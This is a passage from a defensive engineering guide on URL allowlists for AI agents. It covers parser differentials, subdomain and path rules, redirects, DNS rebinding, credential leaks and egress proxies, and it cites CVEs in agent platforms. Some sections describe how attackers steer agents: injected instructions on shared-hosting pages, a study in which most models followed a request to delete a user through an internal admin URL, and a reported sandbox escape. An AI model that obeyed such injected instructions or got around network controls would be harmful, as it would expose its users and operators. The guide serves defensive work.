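The 2026 flaws in Open WebUI and vLLM show that these differences remained in widely used software after they were published. Work on the URL Standard has continued. In July, Denicola (2026) reported in its issue tracker that he had used the coding agents Codex and Claude to write fuzzers for an open problem in the standard. The fuzzers found one remaining gap, hosts such as `①.2.3.4`, whose unusual characters turn into an IPv4 address. The current standard has a validation error for such hosts.

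### Using one parser

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, argues in *Don't mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022) that a program should use a single URL parser throughout. If it checks whether a URL is safe with one parser and connects using another, the check may not apply to the actual request. He says following a standard isn't enough because there are two, and many parsers fall somewhere between them. Since 2018, curl's library has let programs call the same parser it uses for transfers.

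van Kesteren (2026), commenting in the URL Standard's issue tracker, gives similar advice. He would never filter unparsed input and would make the whole system use one parser. The two men disagree about which rules that parser should follow. Stenberg complains that WHATWG has moved furthest from the older shared standard and keeps changing its own. van Kesteren objects that curl implements neither specification and considers its tolerance of malformed input a security problem. For a reviewer, it matters more that the checker and client match than which side is right.

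The work needed to apply the same parsing rules to the check and the request depends on the software. A JavaScript program that checks with `URL` and sends with the built-in `fetch()` does this with no extra work. In Python, the developer has to find out which parser the HTTP library uses and check again after upgrades. vLLM is an example of what can happen when a program has two clients. If the client is a separate browser, the checker may not have access to its parser.

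### Sending a rebuilt URL

When the checker and the client can't use the same parser, the checker can remove the ambiguity before the client receives the URL. Stenberg suggests parsing the URL once and passing on the separate parts. Most HTTP clients expect a complete URL, so in practice the program builds a new one from the approved parts, as both checkers in the previous section do.

For `http` and `https`, the output of a WHATWG parser has exactly two slashes after the scheme, no tabs or backslashes in the host, and a slash after the authority. That last slash also prevents the confusion over `#` that made it possible to bypass Log4j's allowlist. The client may still use a different parser, but both specifications divide this output in the same way.

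The main drawback is that rebuilding the URL can change it. A server that expects a literal backslash in a path will receive a slash, and a link may stop working if the server has signed its exact spelling. The developer must also ensure that every network request uses the rebuilt string.

Correcting one known kind of malformed URL by hand is less reliable. Sonar's *Security Implications of URL Parsing Differentials* reproduces a fix that changes every backslash to a slash before parsing. The fix doesn't handle tabs or repeated @ signs, and it protects the request only if the client receives the changed URL.

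### Refusing malformed input

The strictest remedy is to refuse every URL that produces one of WHATWG's validation errors. This would have stopped the Open WebUI attack, since `http://127.0.0.1:6666\@1.1.1.1` contains a forbidden backslash, but not the auth-fetch-mcp attack, because an IPv4-mapped IPv6 address is valid.

JavaScript's `URL` class repairs these errors without reporting them, so a developer needs another library or a separate test to detect them. Refusing every URL that contains one also breaks real links. For instance, a space in a path is an error, but browsers routinely encode it. An agent can handle refusals better than a browser can, because the checker can return the reason and the model can retry with a corrected URL.

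A simpler test accepts only a plain authority and rejects spaces, backslashes and control characters anywhere in the URL:

```js
const plainUrl =
  /^https?:\/\/[a-z0-9.-]+(:[0-9]+)?([/?#][^\x00-\x20\\]*)?$/i;

if (!plainUrl.test(requested))
  throw new Error("write the URL in its plain form");
```

The program should run this test on absolute URLs before the origin check. The test rejects every URL in the table of malformed forms and both backslash attacks. It also rejects some legitimate addresses, including IPv6 addresses, hosts with underscores and names with non-English letters. A developer who needs names with non-English letters can convert them to their `xn--` form first.

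The pattern filters unparsed text, which van Kesteren advises against, but it can only refuse a URL, and approval still depends on the origin comparison. Alternative IPv4 spellings such as `2852039166` pass the pattern, so a tool that allows the open web but blocks private addresses still has to check the address the client will use.

Sending a rebuilt URL is the most useful of these measures for an origin allowlist because the developer doesn't need to know every URL form that parsers interpret differently. It takes one line of code and gives a second chance to stop a request if someone later changes the code to send the original text.

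## Writing allowlist entries: hosts, subdomains, ports and paths

The checkers shown earlier take whole origins as entries, so `https://docs.example.com` admits one scheme, one host and one port. Most agent products accept a bare host name instead. In some products `example.com` admits only that host, while in others it also admits every subdomain, such as `docs.example.com`. The same list can therefore admit more hosts when a developer copies it from one product to another.

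### One entry in seven products

Docker gives the same allowlist entry opposite meanings in two of its products. According to Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the entry `example.com` in the page-reading tool for its agents matches the host and all its subdomains. A developer writes `.example.com` or `*.example.com` to allow only the subdomains. The tool also accepts IP addresses and ranges. The range `10.0.0.0/8` covers every address that begins with 10, but it matches only when the URL contains the address itself, so a URL with a host name that resolves to 10.1.2.3 doesn't match.

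In Docker's sandboxes for running agents, `example.com` covers only that host, `*.example.com` covers one level of subdomain, and `**.example.com` covers any depth, according to Docker's *Policy concepts*.

The table adds five more products, with details from each product's maker: Anthropic's web fetch tool (*Server tools*), the firewall around GitHub's Copilot coding agent, OpenAI's Codex on a user's own machine (*Agent approvals & security*), the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the sandbox in the Cursor code editor (*sandbox.json reference*).

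| Product | `example.com` covers | `*.example.com` covers | Can an entry set the scheme? | Can it set the port? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's fetch tool | The host and all subdomains | Subdomains only | No | No |
| Anthropic's web fetch tool | The host and all subdomains | Nothing: the API returns an error | No | Not documented |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | The host and all subdomains | Not documented | Yes, if the entry is a URL | Not documented |
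| OpenAI's Codex, run locally | The host only | Subdomains only | Not documented | Not documented |
| Anthropic's Claude Code sandbox | The host, and apparently no subdomains | Subdomains | No | Yes |
| Cursor's sandbox | The host only | The host and all subdomains | No | No |
| Docker's sandboxes | The host only | One level of subdomain | No | Yes |

In local Codex, `**.example.com` matches `example.com` and its subdomains. For Codex tasks that run on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* provides a preset list of bare domain names but doesn't specify whether they include subdomains. The entry `pythonhosted.org` suggests that they do, because Python packages come from `files.pythonhosted.org`. But the list contains both `microsoft.com` and `packages.microsoft.com`, and the second would be redundant if bare names included subdomains. A developer has to test this by requesting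 a subdomain.

### Scheme and port

An entry without a scheme usually allows unencrypted `http` as well as `https`, and an entry without a port usually allows every port on the host. Allowing every port adds little risk for a public documentation site but a lot on the user's own machine, where databases and debugging tools often accept connections without a password. In Claude Code's sandbox, `127.0.0.1` on its own lets commands reach every local port, and Anthropic gives `127.0.0.1:8080` as an entry that allows only one.

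IPv6 addresses need square brackets if a port may follow. Without them, `::1:443` could mean port 443 on `::1` or one longer address. If the entry is on a blocklist, Claude Code blocks both. If it is on an allowlist, Claude Code admits only port 443 on `::1`, or drops the entry. For both lists, it errs towards refusing a request, which is a good rule for any ambiguous entry.

Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, comes closer to the origin format. Its server for agents has an `--allowed-origins` option, and the example in Playwright's *Networking and Security* is `https://www.good.com`, which includes the scheme. A new checker should take a full origin and use a separate field to specify whether subdomains are allowed, so that a reviewer can't misread the entry.

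### The subdomain test

A host belongs to an approved domain if it equals the approved name or ends in a dot followed by that name. If `example.com` is approved, this rule allows `docs.example.com` and `a.b.example.com` but rejects `badexample.com` and `example.com.attacker.example`.

In JavaScript, using `parseWebUrl` from the earlier checker, an entry can carry the extra field like this:

```js
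const entries = [
  { url: parseWebUrl("https://docs.example.com"), subdomains: false },
  { url: parseWebUrl("https://example.net"), subdomains: true },
];

function covers(entry, u) {
  const name = entry.url.hostname;
  return u.protocol === entry.url.protocol
    && u.port === entry.url.port
    && (u.hostname === name
        || (entry.subdomains && u.hostname.endsWith("." + name)));
}
```

The scheme and port still have to match exactly. The program approves a parsed URL if `covers` returns true for any entry, and then sends the URL's `href` as before.

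Python needs an extra check, because its parser accepts almost any text as a host. Take this URL:

`https://attacker.example\.example.com/`

Python's `urlsplit` returns the host `attacker.example\.example.com`, which ends in `.example.com` and passes. The `requests` library ends the host at the backslash and contacts `attacker.example`. The URL contains no login, so a test for userinfo doesn't help. Comparing whole origins would have refused this host, since it equals no entry, but a test of the ending alone lets the attacker write anything before the last dot. The Python version should therefore accept only ordinary host names:

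```python
import re

PLAIN_HOST = re.compile(r"[a-z0-9-]+(\.[a-z0-9-]+)*")

def covers_host(name, host):
    return PLAIN_HOST.fullmatch(host) is not None and (
        host == name or host.endswith("." + name))
```

The earlier Python checker also copied the authority from the approved entry into the outgoing URL. An entry that covers subdomains has no single authority to copy, so the program must build one from the host and port it just checked.

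Wildcards are safe only at the left-hand end of a name, because the right-hand end determines who controls it. Vercel, a hosting company that also runs sandboxes, accepts a wildcard for any dot-separated part of a name. Its documentation gives `www.*.com` as a valid pattern that matches `www.example.com`, but the pattern also matches the `www` host of any `.com` domain an attacker registers. Claude Code accepts `example.*` in its rules for fetching pages, but the rule has no effect on sandboxed commands.

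### When to allow subdomains

Subdomains are worth allowing if one organisation controls every name under the domain and the agent needs hosts that nobody can list in advance, such as numbered download servers. If the agent needs two or three known hosts, separate entries are safer and take a minute longer to write.

A subdomain entry also covers names that don't exist yet. A company that allows all subdomains of its own domain so that an agent can read the staff handbook may also give the agent access to its payroll system and any test servers it adds later. Old names are a risk too. If the company stops using a cloud service but leaves a DNS record pointing to it, a stranger may be able to claim the abandoned address and publish content under the company's domain.

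### Shared hosting

Under some domains, such as `github.io`, each subdomain belongs to a different customer. An entry for `*.github.io` allows all of them, and so does plain `github.io` in any product that includes subdomains automatically. An attacker then needs only a free account to put instructions on a page that the agent is allowed to read. Collecting stolen data through a GitHub site is harder, because its owner gets no log of visitors. If a hosting company runs its customers' own programs, an attacker can use a site there both to post instructions and to collect the data.

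The vendors' own examples include entries of this kind. Docker allows `.githubusercontent.com`, while Cursor allows `*.githubusercontent.com` and `*.googleapis.com`. GitHub serves files in users' public projects from `raw.githubusercontent.com`, with the user's name in the path, so even an entry for that exact host admits files from any user. The list for Codex's cloud tasks includes `azure.com`. Microsoft gives its customers' virtual machines names under `cloudapp.azure.com`, so if that entry covers subdomains, an attacker could rent a machine that the agent is allowed to contact. Such entries are useful because many programs download components from these hosts, but a developer shouldn't copy them into the list for an agent that only reads documentation.

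The Public Suffix List can catch some of these mistakes. A program finds a host's registrable domain by taking the longest ending on the list that matches the name and adding the next part to the left. For `sub.www.example.com`, the ending is `com`, so the registrable domain is `example.com`. `github.io` is itself on the list, so there is no part to add and WHATWG's procedure returns null.

A program that loads the allowlist can use that last case to reject any entry that covers the subdomains of a name with no registrable domain, because different people can register names directly under it. This test rejects `com`, `github.io` and `githubusercontent.com`, which is on the Public Suffix List at GitHub's request.

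A domain may be a shared host even if it isn't on the Public Suffix List, because hosting companies have to request a listing and some never do. Software may also use an outdated copy of the list that lacks recent additions, which is why WHATWG doesn't treat the list as a hard security boundary. WHATWG advises anyone who relies on registrable domains to consider including the scheme in the decision. An agent's allowlist should therefore approve subdomains over `https` only.

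### Names that look alike

Domain names can contain letters from most of the world's scripts, and some of those letters look identical. Anthropic gives the example of `аmazon.com`, which starts with a Cyrillic "а" and looks the same as `amazon.com` but is a different domain.

DNS stores such names in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols. A WHATWG parser converts them in three steps:

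1. It replaces variant characters with their standard forms. For example, capitals become small letters and the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting become ordinary ones.
2. It splits the name at the dots and leaves any part that is already ASCII as it is.
3. In each remaining part, it writes the ASCII letters first, then a hyphen and a short code for the other characters, and puts `xn--` in front.

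The code, called Punycode, records each non-ASCII character and its position. In the false `аmazon`, the ASCII letters are `mazon`, so the Cyrillic "а" could go in any of six places. It is character 1,072 in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. Punycode counts from 128, the first number after ASCII, so it records (1,072 − 128) × 6 + 0 = 5,664, where the 0 stands for the first place. Punycode writes 5,664 as `3ve`, so the domain becomes `xn--mazon-3ve.com`.

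That number decodes to only one character and one place, so two names have the same converted form only if the first step already made them identical. A checker that compares converted forms won't match `xn--mazon-3ve.com` to `amazon.com`, however alike the displayed names look.

The allowlist entry and the requested host need the same conversion rules. WHATWG's rules turn `☕.example` into `xn--53h.example`, while a stricter standard from 2008 forbids the name. Python's built-in `idna` codec follows rules from 2003 and turns `faß.example` into `fass.example`, which may belong to someone else, whereas WHATWG's parser turns the same name into `xn--fa-hia.example`. The program should convert the entry and the host with one library and send the converted host to the client.

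Anthropic warns that look-alike names can bypass domain filters. With an allowlist, this normally requires a person to approve the wrong name first. Suppose an attacker asks a team to add a documentation site, but spells its domain with Cyrillic look-alike letters. The reviewer mistakes it for the familiar name and pastes it into the list. The checker then admits the attacker's site because that name is on the list.

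Anthropic recommends using ASCII names where possible and auditing the list for suspicious characters. The program that loads the list can enforce ASCII names by rejecting any entry with a non-ASCII character, so developers must write international names in their `xn--` form. This rule also catches invisible characters, which WHATWG considers worse than look-alikes. It doesn't catch look-alikes within ASCII, such as `exarnple.com` for `example.com`, where `rn` resembles `m` in many typefaces. Whoever approves an entry should therefore get the name from a source other than the request to add it.

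### Entries with paths

An entry with a path admits only part of a site. This is most useful on a host shared by unrelated users. For example, `https://raw.githubusercontent.com/our-team/` would admit only one account's files. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent accepts entries like this. In GitHub's example, `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` admits everything below that path but refuses `/project-2`, other hosts and the `ftp` scheme. Coder, which makes development environments, lets a rule in its agent firewall combine a host, a path and an HTTP method such as `GET`.

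GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a separate product, filters paths with SSL Bump, a proxy feature that decrypts `https` traffic. In Docker's sandboxes, the proxy blocks a connection if a path rule applies and it can't inspect the traffic.

Other products don't enforce paths. Cursor ignores them. Anthropic once listed `example.com/blog` as a supported entry for its web fetch tool, but under its current rules an entry with a path never matches a fetched URL, although path entries do work for web search. The mistake soon becomes obvious on a fetch allowlist because the tool refuses the page, but a blocklist entry such as `example.com/private` blocks nothing and produces no error.

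Checking a path correctly is harder than checking a host, because the server decides what the path means. These requests all begin with text that seems to satisfy an entry for `/project-1`:

| Requested path | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| `/project-10/` | A prefix without a final slash also matches longer names |
| `/project-1/../project-2/` | `..` means "go up one level", so the request is for `/project-2/` |
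| `/project-1/..%2Fproject-2/` | The parser leaves `%2F` alone, but some servers decode it to a slash |
| `/project-1/..;/project-2/` | Some Java servers discard the semicolon and read `..` |

Ending the entry with a slash fixes the first case. Comparing the path from a WHATWG parser fixes the second, because the parser resolves `..` before the comparison. The last two cases depend on the server. Docker doesn't allow `..` in the path of any rule and doesn't allow percent-encoding in rules set on a single machine, so that each rule has only one spelling. A checker can similarly refuse any requested path that contains a percent sign or a semicolon. This breaks links to files with spaces in their names, which a developer may accept for a package server but probably not for a wiki.

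Path entries are harder to enforce for browser agents, because browsers don't treat a path as a security boundary. If the agent opens a page under `https://example.edu/~alice/`, a script on that page can request a page under `/~bob/` with the user's cookies and read the response. The script can also change the path in the address bar without loading anything, so a checker can't rely on the address bar to identify the page. To enforce a path entry, the checker has to examine every request the browser makes, including those from scripts.

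A fetch tool that runs no scripts avoids these problems, so a path entry is a reasonable extra limit for it. In a browser, two parties who share a host can interfere with each other whatever the allowlist contains. The hosting company can prevent this by giving each customer a separate subdomain, as GitHub does under `github.io`. The developer can then approve one customer's origin.

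## Keeping the request on the approved origin: redirects, DNS and credentials

An origin check approves a URL before the client connects. The client can still end up elsewhere, because the approved server may redirect it, or the host name may resolve to a different machine by the time the client looks it up. A program may also save a URL and use it later without the check. Even a request that reaches an approved origin can carry a secret that belongs to another origin.

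### Redirects

A redirect is a response with a status code in the 300s and a `Location` header that contains another address. The HTTP standard allows a client to follow it automatically but doesn't require it. Most HTTP libraries follow redirects by default, and the calling program receives only the last response.

Suppose the allowlist contains only `https://docs.example.com`. The site has a login page that sends visitors on to the address in its `next` value, and a click counter, `/out`, that sends them to the address in its `to` value. A page that forwards visitors to any address in its query is an open redirect. An attacker can chain the two:

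| Request | Response | On the allowlist? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/login?next=/out?to=https://attacker.example/x` | Redirect to `/out?to=https://attacker.example/x` | Yes |
| `https://docs.example.com/out?to=https://attacker.example/x` | Redirect to `https://attacker.example/x` | Yes |
| `https://attacker.example/x` | The attacker's page | No |

A checker that examines only the requested URL or the first redirect misses any later redirect to an unapproved origin. Checking the final address after the client has followed the chain is too late, because the attacker's server has already received the request and any data in the URL path. WHATWG advises programmers who want to exclude redirected responses to do so in the call itself, so that an unsafe response can't leak by accident.

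A request can do damage even if the response is discarded. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a test application for concert tickets, with an administration interface that only programs on the same machine could reach. An attacker who could only chat with the application's assistant told it to open an address on that interface that deletes a user. With no restriction on URLs, five of the seven models did so in all ten trials. The test involved no redirects, but a redirect to the same address would also delete the user.

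If a tool allows the open web and blocks only private addresses, an attacker can send the redirect from their own server and doesn't need an open redirect on another site. WeKnora, Tencent's framework for searching and answering questions about documents, was vulnerable to such redirects when importing a document from a URL. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-30247* (2026), it checked the first URL thoroughly, including for private addresses and cloud metadata services, but didn't check redirect targets. Version 0.2.12 fixed the flaw.

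### Refusing redirects or checking each one

The JavaScript checker shown earlier sets `redirect: "error"`, which makes the call fail when the server responds with a redirect. This is the best choice for a service with fixed addresses, but a nuisance for documentation, where pages move often and many links depend on redirects.

The alternative is to switch off automatic following and put every new address through the same check before connecting. This function uses `approve` from the earlier code:

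```js
async function fetchChecked(requested) {
  let url = approve(requested);
  for (let redirects = 0; redirects <= 5; redirects++) {
    const response = await fetch(url, { redirect: "manual" });
    const location = response.headers.get("location");
    if (response.status < 300 || response.status > 399 || !location)
      return response;
    await response.body?.cancel();
    const next = approve(new URL(location, url).href);
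    url = next;
  }
  throw new Error("too many redirects");
}
```

`Location` often contains a relative link, so the function combines it with the current URL before checking the result. In the example above, the function would make the first two requests and throw an error before the third. The limit of five stops endless loops. An early version of the HTTP standard recommended that number, while WHATWG's `fetch()` allows 20.

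The function works in Node.js, which returns the redirect response with its headers. In a browser, the `manual` setting hides the status and the new address from scripts, so the function would return an empty response.

It also handles only requests that read a page. If an agent sends data with `POST` and the server responds with status 307 or 308, a client that follows the redirect resends the data to the new address. A tool that submits data should refuse redirects unless it has a specific need for them.

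A browser agent has to check every request the browser makes against the allowlist, because a page can use a script or an HTML refresh instruction to open another address without an HTTP redirect.

### A name that changes between the check and the request

An origin contains a host name, but the client connects to an IP address. Whoever controls the domain chooses that address and can change it. Tools meant to keep agents off internal networks therefore look up the name and refuse private addresses. If the client then looks up the name again, an attacker who controls the domain can return a public address for the check and a private one for the request. This attack is called DNS rebinding.

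WeKnora's `web_fetch` tool, which reads web pages for an agent, had this flaw too. Miggo, a security company, reproduces the advisory, which describes this sequence:

1. The agent receives a request to read a page at a domain the attacker controls.
2. The function `validateParams()` looks up the domain. The attacker's DNS server returns 1.1.1.1, a public address, so the URL passes.
3. The tool gives the original URL, still with the domain name in it, to a headless browser, which is a browser without a visible window.
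4. The browser looks up the name itself. The DNS server now returns 127.0.0.1, and the browser opens a page on WeKnora's own machine.
5. The tool returns the contents of that page.

A DNS answer includes a time to live, which is how long, in seconds, a program may reuse the answer. The testers set it to zero so that the browser would not reuse the first answer. They still warn that the attack is unreliable and may take several attempts. This unreliability offers little protection, because an attacker can usually get an agent to try again.

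NVD's *CVE-2026-30858 Detail* (2026) confirms that the flaw affected WeKnora before version 0.3.0, which fixed it, but gives no details of the fix.

The same mistake occurs without a browser. AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, wraps Python's `requests` library in code meant to block internal addresses. The wrapper's `validate_url()` looked up the hostname and approved it, but `requests` then looked it up again, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-31490*. Version 0.6.1 fixed this.

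The risk is much smaller for an origin allowlist than for a tool that can open any public site, because the attacker has to control the DNS records of an approved name. Unlike an `http` entry, an `https` entry also requires the machine at the private address to have a valid certificate for that name, which an internal server is unlikely to have. Without one, the connection fails before the client sends the path or reads anything, although the attacker may still learn whether a port is open.

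### Checking the address at connection time

The remedy is to test the address that the client will actually use:

1. Look up the host name once.
2. Refuse the request if any of the returned addresses is private.
3. Connect to one of the addresses just tested, without another lookup.
4. Keep the original host name for the HTTP request and the certificate check.

A common shortcut is to replace the host name in the URL with the tested IP address. The client then expects a certificate for the IP address and rejects the server's. A developer who turns off certificate checks to get around this creates a larger vulnerability than the one the shortcut was meant to fix. A better option is a client that lets the program supply the address separately from the host name or inspect it just before connecting.

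Python's `ipaddress` module can do the test in the second step:

```python
from ipaddress import ip_address

def is_public(text):
    ip = ip_address(text)
    ip = getattr(ip, "ipv4_mapped", None) or ip
    return ip.is_global and not ip.is_multicast
```

The function's second line handles IPv4-mapped IPv6 addresses, the form that got past auth-fetch-mcp. Alternative spellings such as `2852039166` need no special handling, because the lookup has already converted them to ordinary addresses.

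A separate browser does its own DNS lookups, as WeKnora's did, so the checker can't simply give it a tested IP address. Routing the browser through a proxy that does both the lookup and the test solves this. The proxy also covers the images and scripts that a page loads from other hosts.

Some approved hosts, such as a company's internal documentation server, are meant to have private addresses. The developer should make a separate exception for each of these hosts, limited to its expected address range. A single setting that allows private addresses for every host would also remove the protection from hosts that should only have public addresses.

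### URLs saved for later

Programs often store a URL, for instance in a tool's settings or a scheduled task, and use it days later. If only some of the code that handles URLs calls the checker, an attacker can save a disallowed address through code that doesn't.

FastGPT, a platform for building agents, had two such flaws within months. Its workflow code for making web requests used a function, `isInternalAddress()`, to recognise internal addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34163 Detail*, published in March 2026, the two routes for listing and running MCP tools never called that function, so any user with an account could use these routes to scan the internal network or contact its databases. Version 4.14.9.5 added the check to both routes.

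FastGPT still did not check for internal addresses when a user created or updated a set of MCP tools. NVD's *CVE-2026-44284 Detail* (2026), published in May, describes how a user with permission to manage tools could save an address such as `http://localhost:3000/mcp`. Testing that address directly would have failed, but when a workflow ran later, FastGPT loaded the saved address and connected to it without checking. The server's response then appeared in the workflow's output, according to PolicyLayer's *FastGPT Stored MCP Tool URL SSRF*.

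PolicyLayer reports that version 4.14.17 checks the address when a user saves it and again before the program connects. The later check matters more because a saved address may predate the fix, the team may have since removed its origin from the allowlist, or its DNS records may have changed. The check at saving time is still useful because the user learns about the problem immediately.

FastGPT's developers added the check to one group of routes and then had to add it to another. This suggests putting the check in a single function that every part of the program uses to open connections, so that a new route can't omit it. PolicyLayer's recommendation of an allowlist at the point where the workflow connects is sound for the same reason, although PolicyLayer sells access controls for MCP tools and so has an interest in recommending it.

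### Secrets that travel with a request

Many services identify a caller by a secret in a request header, usually `Authorization`. Some services use their own header, such as `X-Api-Key`, and websites use cookies. A client that resends these headers when it follows a redirect may give the secret to another party, who can normally use it to act as the caller.

Checking the redirect against the allowlist isn't enough to protect credentials. If `https://api.example.com:8443` and `https://docs.example.com` are both approved, a redirect from the first to the second passes, but the documentation site shouldn't receive the API key.

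The standards leave developers to remove some credentials themselves when a request is redirected. The HTTP standard recommends that clients remove `Authorization` and `Cookie` headers they generated themselves, but only that they consider removing those the calling program supplied. WHATWG requires `fetch()` to remove `Authorization` when a redirect leads to a different origin, but a custom header such as `X-Api-Key` stays.

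AutoGPT's developers introduced a leak while trying to make redirects safer. Their wrapper stopped `requests` from following redirects and requested each new address itself. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-31491* (2025), the wrapper sent the original headers each time, including `Authorization` and cookies. AutoGPT's code for reading data from GitHub used this wrapper with the user's GitHub credentials. An open redirect on GitHub's API would have sent those credentials to an attacker, although the advisory's example of such a redirect is hypothetical. Version 0.6.1 fixed this flaw as well. Code that follows redirects itself, as `fetchChecked` does, also has to remove the secrets that the HTTP client would otherwise remove.

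OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, removed the `Authorization`, `Proxy-Authorization`, `Cookie` and `Cookie2` headers when a redirect changed the origin, but it forwarded `X-Api-Key` and `Private-Token`, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32913* (2026). When the origin changes, the fixed version forwards only headers known to be harmless, such as those stating the preferred format. But other parts of OpenClaw handled redirects separately. OSV's *CVE-2026-41345* (2026) records a leak of `Authorization` in media downloads, and Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a leak of custom headers meant for MCP servers.

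A client that drops the `Authorization` header on a redirect to another domain can mistakenly restore it on the next redirect. Go's HTTP client had this bug, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2024-45336*. It dropped the header when `a.com` redirected to `b.com/1`, but if that page then redirected to `b.com/2`, the client restored the header and sent it to `b.com`. The second redirect looked safe on its own because it stayed on one domain.

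These failures are easier to avoid if the program stores each secret under the origin it belongs to. `fetchChecked` needs these additions:

```js
const secrets = new Map([
  ["https://api.example.com:8443", { "X-Api-Key": process.env.API_KEY }],
]);

// before the loop
let headers = secrets.get(new URL(url).origin) ?? {};

// in the loop, just before "url = next"
if (new URL(next).origin !== new URL(url).origin) headers = {};
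```

The call becomes `fetch(url, { headers, redirect: "manual" })`. Once a redirect changes the origin, the headers stay empty for the rest of the chain, which avoids the bug in Go. The model never receives the key and can't control where it is sent.

The comparison has to cover the whole origin. Miggo's *CVE-2025-21620* describes a similar leak in Deno, another program for running JavaScript, and points out that clients should also drop the header when the scheme or port changes. Otherwise, a redirect from `https` to `http` on the same host would send the secret unencrypted, and a redirect to a different port might send it to a different service.

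### Docker's fetch tool

Docker's page-reading tool for agents combines most of these measures. In one of Docker's examples, the allowlist contains only `docs.internal.example.com`, and the tool sends an `Authorization` header with every request. The tool reads the token for that header from an environment variable, so it doesn't appear in the configuration file. Docker's documentation implies these results:

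| Situation | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| The URL's host isn't on the list | Refuses before any network call |
| An approved page redirects to an unlisted host | Refuses before reading data from that host |
| An approved page redirects to a different approved host | Follows, without the configured headers |
| An approved name resolves to a private address | Refuses when connecting, unless `allow_private_ips` is on |

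The last row applies to the example if `docs.internal.example.com` has a private address, as its name suggests. The developer must then also set `allow_private_ips: true`. That setting applies to the whole toolset, so Docker recommends combining it with a narrow allowlist.

By default, the tool refuses loopback addresses, the common private IPv4 ranges, link-local addresses (which include the cloud metadata service at 169.254.169.254), multicast addresses and the unspecified addresses `0.0.0.0` and `::`. It converts IPv4-mapped IPv6 addresses before testing them. The published list doesn't mention `fc00::/7`, the IPv6 private range, or `100.64.0.0/10`, which some providers and private networks use internally. A developer whose network uses either range should test whether the tool refuses it.

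Docker acknowledges that its domain lists compare hosts as text, so a blocklist entry for `169.254.169.254` does not match alternative spellings such as `2852039166`. By default this does little harm, because a check at connection time tests the real address and blocks it. It becomes a problem if a developer turns on `allow_private_ips` and relies on the blocklist to exclude particular machines. Docker suggests listing the alternative spellings too or blocking the address at the network layer. Blocking at the network layer is more dependable, since it is easy to forget a spelling.

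The tool adds the configured headers to every request it starts, so every host on the allowlist receives the token when the agent requests it directly. A bare entry also covers subdomains. A developer should therefore list only hosts that may receive the token. Docker removes the headers when a redirect changes the host, but an origin also includes the scheme and port. As that rule is worded, a redirect from `https` to `http` on the same host would keep the headers, and the allowlist wouldn't block it because its entries can't specify a scheme.

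The address test has one exception, which applies only to names under `docker.com` and `docker.io`. When Docker Desktop is running, it can route requests for these domains through its own proxy settings, and the fetch tool doesn't test the address used for those connections. The tool first looks up the name and requires public addresses, but if the lookup takes longer than two seconds, the request can go through Docker Desktop anyway.

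### What an egress proxy can verify

An egress proxy handles several of these problems without depending on the agent's code. A redirect to another host makes the client request a new tunnel, and the proxy checks that host too. If the proxy resolves the hostname once, checks the resulting address and connects to that address, a later DNS change can't send the request elsewhere. Requests to saved URLs must also go through the proxy, whichever part of the program makes them.

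For `https`, the proxy can usually also read the server name that the client sends at the start of the encrypted connection and compare it with the requested host. The headers are encrypted, so the proxy can't stop the agent from sending one approved site's token to another.

The proxy also can't confirm which site the client requests inside the encrypted tunnel. Content delivery networks serve many customers' sites from the same machines, so code that an agent runs in a shell could request a tunnel to an approved site on such a network and then name a different site in the encrypted request. An ordinary fetch tool won't do this. HTTP status code 421 lets a server reject a request for an origin it isn't set up to serve, but the proxy's operator can't make the network use it.

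Products that enforce an allowlist from outside the agent can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers found a way for agents to get data out of Vercel Sandbox despite its network restrictions.

An operator who needs to check the full request can have the proxy decrypt it by installing the proxy's certificate authority on the agent's machine. The proxy can then compare the whole URL with the allowlist and remove secrets that don't belong to the destination. It can also add the destination's secret itself, so that the agent never holds it. But the proxy can then read everything the agent sends, including passwords, and programs that accept only a particular certificate will stop working.

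## Choosing, approving and retiring origins

A checker can compare origins correctly and still approve a malicious site if that site is on the list. People or programs decide what goes on the list, and an entry that was safe at first can become dangerous when its domain gets a new owner.

### Who controls the entries

Agent products get their entries in four ways, and many products combine them.

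| Source of the entry | Who can change it | How long it lasts | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the developer | The developer, in a new release | Until the user installs a release without it | Nobody rechecks old entries |
| Set by an administrator | Whoever manages the organisation's software | Until someone removes it | One list grows to cover every team's needs |
| Approved by a user | Anyone who answers the prompt | One request, one task or indefinitely | Users approve by habit |
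| Computed for each task | Software, often a model | Until the task ends | The software misjudges what the task needs |

A fixed list suits a tool with one purpose, such as Apify's documentation reader with its two sites. However, users often can't correct the list themselves. If a listed domain changes hands, every installed copy allows access to the new owner's site until the user updates the tool.

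An administrator can react faster but rarely sees individual tasks. A single company-wide list gives an agent that writes advertisements the same access as one that pays invoices, so each kind of agent should have its own list.

User approvals are the best way to handle unexpected needs. But *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a report on a year of running a browser agent in real workflows, warns of "permission overload", in which users get so many requests that they approve them without looking. The report gives no figures, though the claim fits older research on browser warnings. Users may also not understand what they are approving, because a page can contain hidden elements that trigger actions.

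Approving prompts out of habit is most harmful when the approval is permanent, because a careless click on "always allow" adds an entry that nobody has reviewed, whereas "allow once" exposes only one request. The prompt should display the parsed origin, and approval should cover only the current task by default. Requests for permanent entries should go to whoever maintains the list. If that list already covers routine sites, users will see few prompts and have more reason to read them.

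When a product builds its allowlist from several sources, the developer has to decide which takes precedence. In a safe arrangement, an administrator's block always overrides the other sources, a user can add only origins that the administrator hasn't blocked, and a list computed for a task can only remove origins from the combined allowlist.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google announced a list computed for each task in December 2025. Chrome's Gemini agent works in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to a bank, an email account and a shop. A hijacked agent with no limits could copy data from one of these sites to another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which tracks two sets of origins in each session:

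- Read-only origins are those whose content the model may receive. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the set, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.
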